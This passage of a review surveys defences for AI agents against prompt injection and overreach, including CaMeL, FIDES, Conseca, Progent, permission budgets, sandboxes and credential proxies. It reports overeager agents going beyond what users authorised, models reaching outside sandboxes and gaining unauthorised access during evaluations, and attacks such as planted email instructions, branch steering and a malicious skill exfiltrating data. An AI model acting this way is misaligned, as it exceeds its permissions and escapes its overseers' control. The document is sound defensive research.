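|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
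| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

FIDES scored 5.5 percentage points lower than the agent without rules on office tasks and 40 points lower on banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, such as paying a bill, but the agent may no longer make payments once it has read the file. Costa and colleagues regard most of these failures as intended, because an attacker could have written the file.

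The evidence on CaMeL's usefulness is mixed. Its designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the reduction in completed tasks comparatively modest. But *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, found that an adapted version of CaMeL's published code completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. An adapted version may work less well than the original, and the result also depends on how well the chosen model writes programs. CaMeL's protection against attacks seems much more consistent than its completion rate. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add to the prompt.

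### When untrusted data must decide the next step

If a user asks the assistant to do whatever today's to-do list says, the planner can't write the program until it has seen the list. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who accept this limit and write that their designs "explicitly prevent [agents] from solving arbitrary tasks".

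FIDES partly solves this by limiting how much information reaches the planner. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The second model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date and the guests into a placeholder, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An instruction planted in an email can still change the answer, but a yes or no is too short to carry a new command to the planner.

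A designer who relies on this has to count the answers, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million cases. Even a single answer can do harm if it determines whether the agent pays an invoice. Costa and colleagues didn't include restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so the table doesn't show how many tasks these answers would recover.

CaMeL's planner can instead write a branch for each situation it predicts. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A planner that never sees the screen has to prepare for cookie notices, failed clicks and windows already open. Its programs had about 40 branches each, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance that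 leading models had without the restriction.

They also remained vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which an attacker makes the agent take the wrong branch of its program but can't add a new one. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its program included an instruction to deal with cookie notices. Rules for each tool help little here, because a click can have almost any effect.

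*Secure-CUA* (2026) recovers most of the lost performance by planning again at every step. Its planner commits to a small program before the agent reads any untrusted content for that step. On 400 web tasks with three models, the agent completed 53.6%, compared with 55.1% for an undefended agent and 13.2% for a version of CaMeL. Untrusted content can still influence what the agent does within limits set by its designers. Those limits therefore need the same scrutiny as the yes-or-no answers.

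### Releasing private data

A list of permitted readers isn't always enough to decide whether an assistant should send someone private data. Suppose a company's outside accountant isn't on the list for the payroll file. The assistant should send the accountant the file when the user requests it for the annual audit, but shouldn't attach it to a lunch invitation. Always following the list would block the audit request, while adding the accountant to the list would also allow the file to go out with the invitation.

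FIDES's rule for email handles both cases by treating the user's request as permission. In the audit task, the planner decides to send the file after seeing only the request, so the software allows the release even though the accountant isn't on the list. If someone plants an instruction to attach the file to the invitation, the planner could follow it only after seeing untrusted text, so the software would refuse. The rule is fixed, but it works by checking whether the decision came from the task.

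Restricting where data may flow fails when the user's request depends on text someone else wrote. If the user says "send the accountant whatever she asked for", the planner may have to read her email to find out what that is. The software then refuses to send the payroll file, even if she asked for it and the user would agree.

Labels also miss secrets that people can infer from the assistant's behaviour. If it says "no comment" only when the company plans redundancies, that reply reveals the plan. Costa and colleagues prove that their method can stop direct flows of secret data, but not leaks of this kind. They say that preventing these leaks too would essentially mean banning any call that writes to a public place after any call that may read a secret. Such a ban would again block a harmless lunch invitation.

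### Asking the user

Both CaMeL and FIDES can ask the user to approve an action instead of refusing it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a successor to FIDES designed to ask less often. Prudentia gives the planner the rules and the software's labels for the data. Before the planner can read hidden text, it must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it will make afterwards.

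Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text rather than approve each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. This saves effort but makes that one answer more important. If the seventh job is a planted instruction and the user has only skimmed the email, no later question will give them a chance to catch it.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent question for private data, which is whether a document can be cleared for release in general. They argue that the answer depends too much on the situation, so the user should approve each call.

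The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-5. "Approvals" is the average number of questions over all the tasks an agent completed in one run of the benchmark.

| Agent | Completed without approvals | Completed with approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
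| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed slightly more tasks with no human approvals than the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. It used the same rules as FIDES, so much of the performance loss that appears to come from a fixed rule can come from a planner that isn't given the rule. With GPT-4o, Prudentia's planning raised the cost of an office task to about 3.9 cents, compared with 1.0 cent for an ordinary agent with labels.

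The experiment had no real users. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that needed approval and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the attacks. With 7 approval requests instead of 52, users should be less likely to tire and approve too much, but the experiment did not test this.

### A planner that nobody has deceived

These systems protect against outsiders, and their designers assume that the planner is trustworthy. FIDES permits many actions as long as no untrusted text has influenced the planner. Suppose additional training rewards the office assistant for freeing storage space, and it decides to delete a client's correspondence when the user only asked it to tidy up. FIDES's rule allows the deletion because the assistant has read no untrusted text.

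Rules that depend only on who can read the data are more reliable. If a message may go only to people who can already read its contents, a retrained planner can't send the payroll file to an outsider. But FIDES's email rule has an exception for decisions made without untrusted text, which lets the planner release the file. Removing the exception would prevent this, but it would also block the annual audit.

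A capability in Hardy's sense doesn't depend on why the planner acts. If nobody gives the assistant a token for deleting email, neither a stranger's instruction nor a new objective gives it one. But a user who wants old newsletters deleted would have to give it a token for those messages, so the permissions would then depend on the task.

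## Permissions derived from the task description

If deleting old newsletters is justified only when the user asks for it, software could read the request and set the agent's permissions to match. Supporters of this approach argue that no fixed rule can set them correctly. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that whether an email should be deleted can depend on its contents, whether the account is for work or personal use, and whether the user wants to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk. A rule that always allows or always forbids deletion will therefore be wrong in some cases. An administrator can write exceptions, but nobody can foresee every situation, and an agent that does more kinds of work needs more exceptions.

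Noyan adds that companies settled for roles because setting permissions for each task took too much work, and that this is no longer an obstacle with agents. An agent's task already arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions in a fraction of a second. Noyan argues that an agent is easier to govern than an employee in this one respect.

### One action, two requests

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the skills that users install to extend an agent for actions that fit one request but not another. One skill, "deep-work", records and charts a user's periods of concentrated work. When the user asks for the last seven days, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect the computer's network settings and command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked to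 share it.

Under their definition, a sensitive action exceeds the task if the request doesn't authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. To check the second condition, their software reruns the task with the action disabled, and a language model judges whether the agent still did what the user wanted. They found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. A language model wrote the test requests, so the figure measures how many skills can overstep, not how often users encounter the problem.

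The researchers then compared two remedies on 95 of these skills. When they removed the excessive actions, the agent could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When they added a condition stating which requests justify each action, it completed all 249, and the number of excessive actions fell from 472 to 54. They had generated the tasks from paths that lead to the suspect actions, so removal would probably block a smaller share of tasks in everyday use. The result still supports Tsai and Bagdasarian's argument, because many of the removed actions were excessive for one request and necessary for another.

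However, most of the added conditions are sentences in the skill's instructions, which the agent's own model has to read and follow. Some of the 54 excessive actions remained because the model overlooked the relevant sentence. These sentences are not a permission layer, and further training could make the model less likely to follow them.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that context also strongly shaped which permissions users granted, and that different groups of users made similar choices in the same context. A model predicted these choices with 94.4% accuracy when it was highly confident, but with 66.9% accuracy overall when it had no record of the user's earlier choices.

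### Writing rules for one request

An early defence of this kind, the tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo in 2024, chose tools instead of writing rules. A model reads the user's request and picks the tools it will need before it sees any emails, files or web pages. If the user wants a summary of recent emails, the model keeps the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it, so a planted instruction to forward the inbox can't work.

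With the filter, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 7.5% of cases. The filter worked well largely because many of the benchmark's tasks only require reading, while the attacks on them require writing. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The researchers also warned that if an agent does several tasks without clearing its record, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait for a task that gives the agent the tools the attack needs.

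Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, also limits how the agent may use each tool. When a request arrives, a language model writes permission rules for it. The model sees the request, the tools' documentation, some example rules and any other context the developer has chosen to trust, such as the date and the user's list of email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files, so an instruction planted there can't influence the rules. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the rules. Each rule comes with a reason in plain words, which a user can review before the task starts.

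In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Conseca's rules allow the agent to send an email only if the sender's name contains "alice", the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". They forbid all deletions, with the reason "We are not deleting any emails in this task."

The code enforces these rules exactly, but a rule may allow more than it appears to. An address at "work.com.example.net" also contains "@work.com", so whoever owns example.net could receive Alice's mail. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a simpler language for writing rules would help avoid mistakes with such patterns.

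In the paper's test of 20 tasks, the agent completed 12.0 on average with Conseca, almost as many as under the fixed rule that forbade only deletion. Unlike that rule, Conseca blocked the agent from forwarding the emails about security vulnerabilities unless the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. None of the 20 tasks included a request to delete email, so the experiment did not test the example that motivates the system.

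Conseca can't predict which actions a request will need when they depend on untrusted text, as in "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Trusting more context makes the rules more precise but gives attackers more ways to influence them. For example, the prototype trusts file names, so if the assistant saves an attachment under the name its sender chose, that name becomes trusted context for the next request. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it can't distinguish the first copy of a harmless email from the thousandth.

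### Measuring what the task adds

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measures how much a program can gain by reading the task. The test uses 600 requests from employees of TechCorp, a fictional software company with six departments. One call to a language model generated the requests, and a separate call labelled each with the fewest permissions it needs. Most requests need two to four of the 15 possible permissions, which include reading the company database, running code, sending email outside the company and making web requests.

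An agent receives a permission only if three sources agree:

- The role ceiling for the employee's department includes it.
- A classifier that reads the request predicts that the task needs it.
- No fixed ban forbids it in combination with the agent's other permissions.

The classifier is a small language model with 355 million parameters, which Noyan trained on 500 of the requests and tested on the other 100. It gives each permission a confidence score, and riskier permissions need higher scores to be granted. It is separate from the agent, so the agent can't argue for more access.

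The role ceilings don't depend on the current task, but Noyan needed many tasks to get them right. The first version conflicted with the requests 46 times. For instance, the finance department had no access to the issue tracker, which its staff would plausibly need. After Noyan widened some ceilings, clarified the company's rules and generated new requests, only three conflicts remained.

Noyan measures exposure by weighting each permission according to its risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have 2 and three have 1, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31 points. The table shows the average share of these points that each set of layers removed in the 100 test tasks, and how many tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

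| Layers | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks lacking a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role ceiling, classifier and bans | 84.4% | 23% |

The share removed is a poor measure by itself because it includes needed permissions that a layer wrongly withheld, so a layer that refused everything would score 100%. Adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, only because the ceiling withheld permissions that two tasks needed. But the classifier left few unnecessary permissions in place. With the ceiling and classifier together, an average of 4.85 points remained, of which only about 0.53 came from permissions the task didn't need.

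Noyan also compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that received six examples and no further training. With slightly looser settings than in the table, the classifier withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 23%, compared with 11% and 42% for Haiku.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. A classifier should under-grant, meaning withhold a needed permission, in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its precision, the share of its grants that are correct, should average at least 0.90 across the permissions. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Even in this task-based system, a fixed allowlist handled external email better than the classifier did. When Noyan made that substitution, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and under-grants fell from 21% to 18%.

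Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, since a reviewer who checked 60 requests by hand found the labels exactly right for 85% of them. The test also provides limited evidence about real offices, because it used a synthetic company and 100 tasks, and the classifier was trained on requests from the same six departments. Every request was legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier performs under attack.

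### Needs that appear during the work

Noyan's classifier reads only the initial request, but for some tasks the necessary permissions become clear only as the work proceeds. An agent investigating a software failure may at first need only to read the ticket, then to read the code, and then to run it. Granting all three permissions at the start brings the agent closer to the maximum its role allows, but an agent that can read only the ticket can't continue the investigation.

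*Progent* describes a way to change an agent's permissions during a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the task in Alice's to-do email. A language model first writes a rule that allows only a search for that email. The task turns out to be posting a summary of the user's recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes also allowing the tools that read mail and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name.

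An SMT solver, a program that can check whether one logical condition implies another, compares the old and new rules before any change takes effect. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that rules P allow. The new rules P′ are a *narrowing* if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and otherwise they are an *expansion*. Narrowings take effect automatically, but expansions need approval. If an instruction planted in an email tricks the model into proposing to add a tool for sending email, the solver still classes the change as an expansion, so it needs approval.

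The solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. The to-do list and the planted instruction both arrive by email and both call for more tools, so someone has to decide which expansion to allow. People may not decide carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

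In *Progent*'s tests on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and 2.5% succeeded with the initial rules alone. When the rules were also updated and every expansion was approved automatically, the rate was 1.0%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Automatic approval removes the protection against expansions, so the 1.0% result mainly shows that the model wrote good rules. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, which suggests that the requests in this benchmark usually revealed most of what the agent would need.

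### Manipulated task descriptions

If the task description determines the permissions, anyone who can influence the description can influence the permissions. Conseca and *Progent* assume that the user's request is trustworthy. But a user might paste a supplier's email into the request, or ask the assistant to handle a ticket that a customer wrote. If one agent assigns work to another, it writes the text that determines the other agent's permissions. Noyan accepts that the classifier will grant too much if someone tampers with the description.

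Noyan replies that the role ceiling limits the damage, because even a completely misled classifier can't grant anything outside it. The argument is sound, but the amount of protection depends on how low the ceiling is. TechCorp's ceilings ranged from 16 points for the legal department to 26 for engineering and security. Across the test tasks, an attacker who made the classifier approve everything would raise the average exposure from about 5 points to about 22.

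Fixed bans on combinations of permissions can lower this limit. Noyan wrote three bans on pairs that together could leak data, such as reading the database and making web requests. Some departments are exempt from a ban because their work requires the pair. When the classifier was working, the bans removed nothing more because it never granted a banned pair. Noyan then bypassed the classifier and applied the bans to the full role ceilings. Three departments were unaffected because their ceilings contained no banned pair. The table shows the other three.

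| Department | Ceiling before bans | Ceiling after bans | Reduction | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 22.2% |

The bans blocked so many tasks because they took effect before the work started. Every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files, so the ban on combining this with web requests removed web access even from tasks that involved no uploaded file. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks used both permissions in the pair that blocked it. Noyan suggests letting the agent use either permission and then refusing the other, much like the rule against sending email after reading a file. This would avoid most of the blocking in principle, but Noyan has not tested it.

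*Progent* also supports fixed rules for all tasks, and a task's own rules can't override a fixed ban. But the task's rules govern any call that the fixed rules don't cover, so the fixed rules set an upper limit on permissions only if the administrator forbids everything beyond that limit. In the AgentDojo tests, the fixed rules allowed some read-only tools and forbade nothing, so only the task's rules limited the more dangerous tools.

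Other researchers have proposed similar combinations. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to use Conseca alongside rules written by experts, and to ask the user before risky actions such as unlocking a door. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, describe a system that creates a temporary agent for each task and gives it only the personal data the task requires. The software that selects the data adapts with experience, while a firewall with fixed rules checks everything that passes between the agent and outside services. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse, and temporary, task-specific permissions for high-stakes work.

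### A ceiling for the office assistant

Suppose an administrator sets a ceiling on the office assistant's permissions. It may read any file, email colleagues and existing business contacts, and delete newsletters but no other mail. Once it has read the payroll file, it may not send anything outside the company. For each request, software derives a narrower set of permissions, and the assistant may do only what both the ceiling and the narrower set allow.

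| Request | Permissions derived from the request | Permitted under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the budget | Read the budget | Read the budget |
| Clear out my inbox | Delete any email | Delete newsletters |
| Delete the email that contains a password | Delete that email | Nothing |
| Pasted text asks for the payroll file to go to a supplier | Read the payroll file, email the supplier | Read the payroll file |
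| Pasted text asks for the budget to go to a supplier | Read the budget, email the supplier | Read the budget, email the supplier |

In the budget summary task, the ceiling alone would have let the assistant email the budget to any business contact. The narrower grant prevents this. When the user asks the assistant to clear out the inbox, the derived permission is too broad, but the ceiling still protects the user's other mail.

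Deleting the password is the kind of case Tsai and Bagdasarian have in mind. The permission derived from the request is right, but the fixed ceiling blocks it. The administrator could raise the ceiling to allow all deletions, but then nothing would protect the inbox when the derived permission is too broad.

In the last two rows, the user has pasted in a supplier's email that contains an extra instruction. The ceiling keeps the payroll file inside the company but allows the budget to be sent out, because the assistant is normally allowed to send files to suppliers. Banning all files to suppliers would prevent this leak, but it would also block purchase orders.

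### Charging the agent for permissions

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system called elastic least privilege, which doesn't derive permissions from the task description. An agent starts with a few permissions and requests others as it works, within limits set by its owner. It receives each extra permission for a limited time and pays for it from a budget that gradually refills. A fixed ceiling forbids dangerous combinations at any price. The cost per minute is:

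cost = s × the sum of h × w over all the extra permissions held

Here w is the power of a permission, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and a way to send data out or change something. The value of s is 1.5 when the agent has one of these three and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third. Dropping a permission doesn't reset s, because the agent's record may still contain what it read.

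In their example, a coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. To repair a failed build in a public project, it could request read and write access together for 20 minutes, which would use 240 units. If it instead reads for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for another six and then gives up both, it uses only 93.

In a second case, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private projects, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget runs out. The ceiling stops it from publishing anything. These figures come from a simulation that Parkinson and colleagues built to illustrate the idea, and it involved no real agent.

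They prove that the agent's extra exposure, measured as power multiplied by time, can't exceed the initial budget plus refills and any additions the owner approves. This holds for any task and any model behavior, as long as all the agent's access goes through the system, the labels for private data and outside channels are correct, and the system can withdraw permissions promptly. But limiting exposure doesn't limit harm, because an agent can leak a file in seconds. The owner also needs some idea of the upcoming work to choose the budget, since a small one blocks useful tasks and a large one hardly restrains the agent.

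It is also unclear whether a language model would try to save its budget. Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing this on the 544 scenarios in which Yang and colleagues counted needlessly powerful tool choices. The test would compare agents that see no prices, agents that see prices but have no spending limit, and agents whose budget can run out.

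## Sandboxes and network limits

A permission budget restrains an agent only if every action the agent takes counts against it. That is hard to ensure when the agent runs its own code. A sandbox lets the code run but limits the files, processes and networks it can reach.

### What a sandbox restricts

An ordinary program must send a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system, to open a file or contact a website. The kernel carries out the request or refuses it. A sandbox gives the kernel extra rules for one program and every program it starts. Any command that deletes a file must send a request to the kernel, so an agent can't avoid a rule against deletion by choosing a different command.

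Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the manual for Claude Code, lists the default rules. Sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer but can change files only in the folder where the agent is working. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic and checks each destination's domain (such as github.com) against an approved list. If a domain isn't on the list, the software asks the user.

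According to the manual, file limits and network limits are each weak without the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system's settings to give itself network access.

None of these rules refers to a task, but past tasks leave their mark on them. When a tool needs a new domain, the user can approve it permanently, and the approval outlasts the job. Let P(g) again be the permissions that task g needs. If the user approves everything permanently, then after n tasks the sandbox permits at least:

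F = P(g₁) ∪ P(g₂) ∪ … ∪ P(gₙ)

Suppose an agent downloads a chart library on Monday and posts to a messaging service on Tuesday. On Wednesday, it can still reach both sites while it works on salary data. Administrators can prevent this by blocking every domain they haven't approved themselves. Writable folders are harder to control because the software merges the company's list with the project's and the user's, so users can add to the company's list.

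A new task can also fail because the sandbox is too restrictive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability and some tools don't work in isolation.

### Three kinds of sandbox

| Type | What enforces it | What it can isolate | Effort to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The computer's own kernel | Chosen programs and any programs they start | Low |
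| Container | Usually the same kernel | A whole development environment | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one computer | A complete operating system with its own kernel | High |

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is of the first kind and covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, and so do the connectors to other services. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises against relying on the built-in sandbox alone when nobody is watching the agent. The user can instead put the whole agent inside a sandbox, a container or a virtual machine.

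A virtual machine gives the strongest separation. Programs in an ordinary container share a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a serious flaw in that kernel can expose everything. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and if a program exploits a flaw in it, the hypervisor still separates that program from the user's files.

Someone also has to make sure that the agent runs inside the boundary. Claude Code can enforce only its built-in sandbox, so a company that prefers containers or virtual machines needs other software to stop employees from running the agent outside them. By default, if the built-in sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless an administrator has configured it to stop.

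Such mistakes happen in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment had given the models internet access, so a guarantee that assumes a correctly configured sandbox doesn't cover those runs.

### Keys that stay outside

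Passwords, access tokens and other credentials need separate treatment, because a thief can still use a stolen credential after the agent has stopped. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer than instructing the agent never to reveal them.

Let x be everything that enters the sandbox during a run, including files, messages, random numbers and replies from websites. Let y be everything that leaves it. Then:

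y = f(x)

Here f stands for whatever the agent and its programs do. If changing the key doesn't change x, it doesn't change y either, so nobody can learn the key from y. This holds for any f. A new task, a retrained model or a planted instruction changes f, but none of them can add information to y that wasn't in x.

The argument holds only if the key isn't in any folder the agent can read and no outside service includes the key in a reply. Both conditions can be checked without knowing the task.

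The agent can still use services that require the key if a proxy outside its environment adds the key to each outgoing request, as Anthropic recommends. The container software company Docker has a similar design, where the sandbox contains only a placeholder and a proxy on the user's computer replaces it with the real credential.

Keeping a key outside the sandbox prevents an agent from stealing it but not from misusing it. If a proxy adds the office assistant's mail password to every request, the assistant can't copy the password, but it can send any email that the proxy accepts. The proxy therefore needs its own rules. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a proxy for the cloud version of Claude Code, which often has to upload changes to a shared software project. The agent holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy. The proxy checks this credential,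 confirms that the changes are going to the branch (a separate line of work within the project) chosen for the session, and only then attaches the real token. The real token stays outside the sandbox for every task, but the permitted branch depends on the task.

A model's own judgement is a poor substitute for sandboxes and network limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a controlled exercise from that February in which a researcher deceived an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request. The agent sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, checks that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes detected nothing unusual. Limits on file or network access would have worked regardless of who made the request.

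### The same models behind different limits

That account is the most detailed public evidence on sandboxes in everyday use. It covers three products that run Claude models under very different limits.

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, can also write and run code. The code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. The code can't access the user's computer. This makes serious damage unlikely, but it also means the service can't reorganise a folder on someone's laptop.

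Claude Code works on the developer's own machine, because a programming agent needs the project's files and tools. At first it could read freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this was reasonable because most Claude Code users are developers, who can read a shell command and judge the risk.

Claude Cowork does general office work, and many of its users can't read shell commands, so asking them to approve one wouldn't protect anyone. Anthropic therefore put Cowork in a virtual machine that contains only two folders from the user's computer, one chosen by the user and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside, and the virtual machine gets a token that has fewer rights and lasts for one session. The software can make a folder read-only, allow all changes, or allow changes but no deletions.

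Anthropic set the limits without knowing any user's task, but it did know what kind of work each product would do and who would supervise it. An office assistant that only summarises and edits documents in one folder could work under a single limit all year. If its user asked it to repair the company's website, it would need access that this limit blocks.

Isolation caused problems that the designers discovered later. When the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, any failure to start the machine made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the part that runs the model out of the machine, so that it could help the user fix the problem, and left code execution inside. It also moved locally installed connectors outside, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators now decide which of these connectors to allow. Companies' security software can't monitor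 activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators rely on event logs that they retrieve afterwards.

### When people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code's original design depended on users reading each permission request, but Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work and only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests they examined the plans more closely.

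Many users have also turned off some or all of the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allow an interpreter, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a programming session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of such commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and the exact figures may not carry over. It is harder to attribute the decline within a session to these lower stakes,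 and the decline means that the same person provides less protection during a long task.

Anthropic tried two remedies. The first was an operating-system sandbox, which let Claude Code run most commands without asking because they could do little outside the project. It cut permission prompts by 84%, a figure that TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, attributes to Anthropic's internal testing. Users may read the remaining prompts more carefully. But the figure measures only the reduction in interruptions, and a sandbox with no limits would reduce them by 100%.

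The second remedy, called auto mode, replaces the user's approval with an automatic check. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether the user authorised the next action. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. Unlike a sandbox, which applies the same limits to every request, this check depends on what the user has asked for.

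The check caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. It missed about nine of only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may or may not want the work's history erased. No fixed list could determine which the user meant, and a model that reads the request can still get it wrong.

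The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless tool calls made by Anthropic's employees. If blocks were independent, a task with 100 such calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one block. A blocked agent usually tries another method, so a block often only delays the task. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of testers, a higher share than it blocked in the real cases.

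Most of these figures come from real use, which is rare in this field. But the company was measuring its own products, and nobody ran the same tasks under each kind of limit, so some comparisons are hard to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The check may have prevented some harm, but users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The study of testers avoids this problem by giving people and software the same commands, but it compares reviewers rather than tasks.

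The figures also leave out the tasks that a sandbox made impossible. To find out how well one limit suits many jobs, researchers would need to give agents varied tasks with and without it, then count the harmful actions and unfinished tasks.

In *How we contain Claude across products*, a short comment on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) praises the article for detail that makers of sandboxes rarely provide. Willison finds it hard to know how far to trust a product without such detail.

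### A destination is more than a place

Anthropic describes a case in which the sandbox worked as designed, but data still left Cowork's virtual machine through a destination that was correctly on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by tying permission to the session's own credentials.

The rule granted every function available at the place it named. For example, the office assistant might be allowed to contact the company's file-sharing site to fetch documents, but the site may also let users publish files, invite outsiders and empty folders. A list of domains permits either all these functions or none. If ten approved sites offer 50 functions each, a list with ten entries grants 500 permissions, most of which nobody has considered.

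The access that a list of approved domains grants can also grow while the list stays the same, so inspecting the list alone won't reveal the change. A site's owner may add a function months after the administrator approved the domain. Anthropic warns that connectors running on someone else's servers can likewise change their behaviour at any time after a company has reviewed them.

A proxy can apply narrower rules only if it can read the requests. The standard proxy in Claude Code can read the site's name but not the contents of encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain can let data out. A company can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic and checks what each request would do. The company then has to write rules for functions instead of sites, which takes longer and requires knowing more about what its agents will be asked to do.

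Checking whose credentials accompany a request avoids some of this work. Like a capability, the session's token carries a particular user's authority, and the same check works for every task. But the check doesn't limit what the agent does with that authority. If the user's account may delete a shared folder, a request with that user's token may delete it too.

The established parts of Anthropic's sandboxes, including the hypervisor and the container software, proved dependable. A proxy that the company had built itself failed in this case. Security engineers would expect this, because many attackers and researchers had already tested the established software. But each company has to adapt the rules about network destinations to its own work, so those rules will often be the newest part of a sandbox.

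### Describing the sandbox to the model

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested recent Claude models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. The models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

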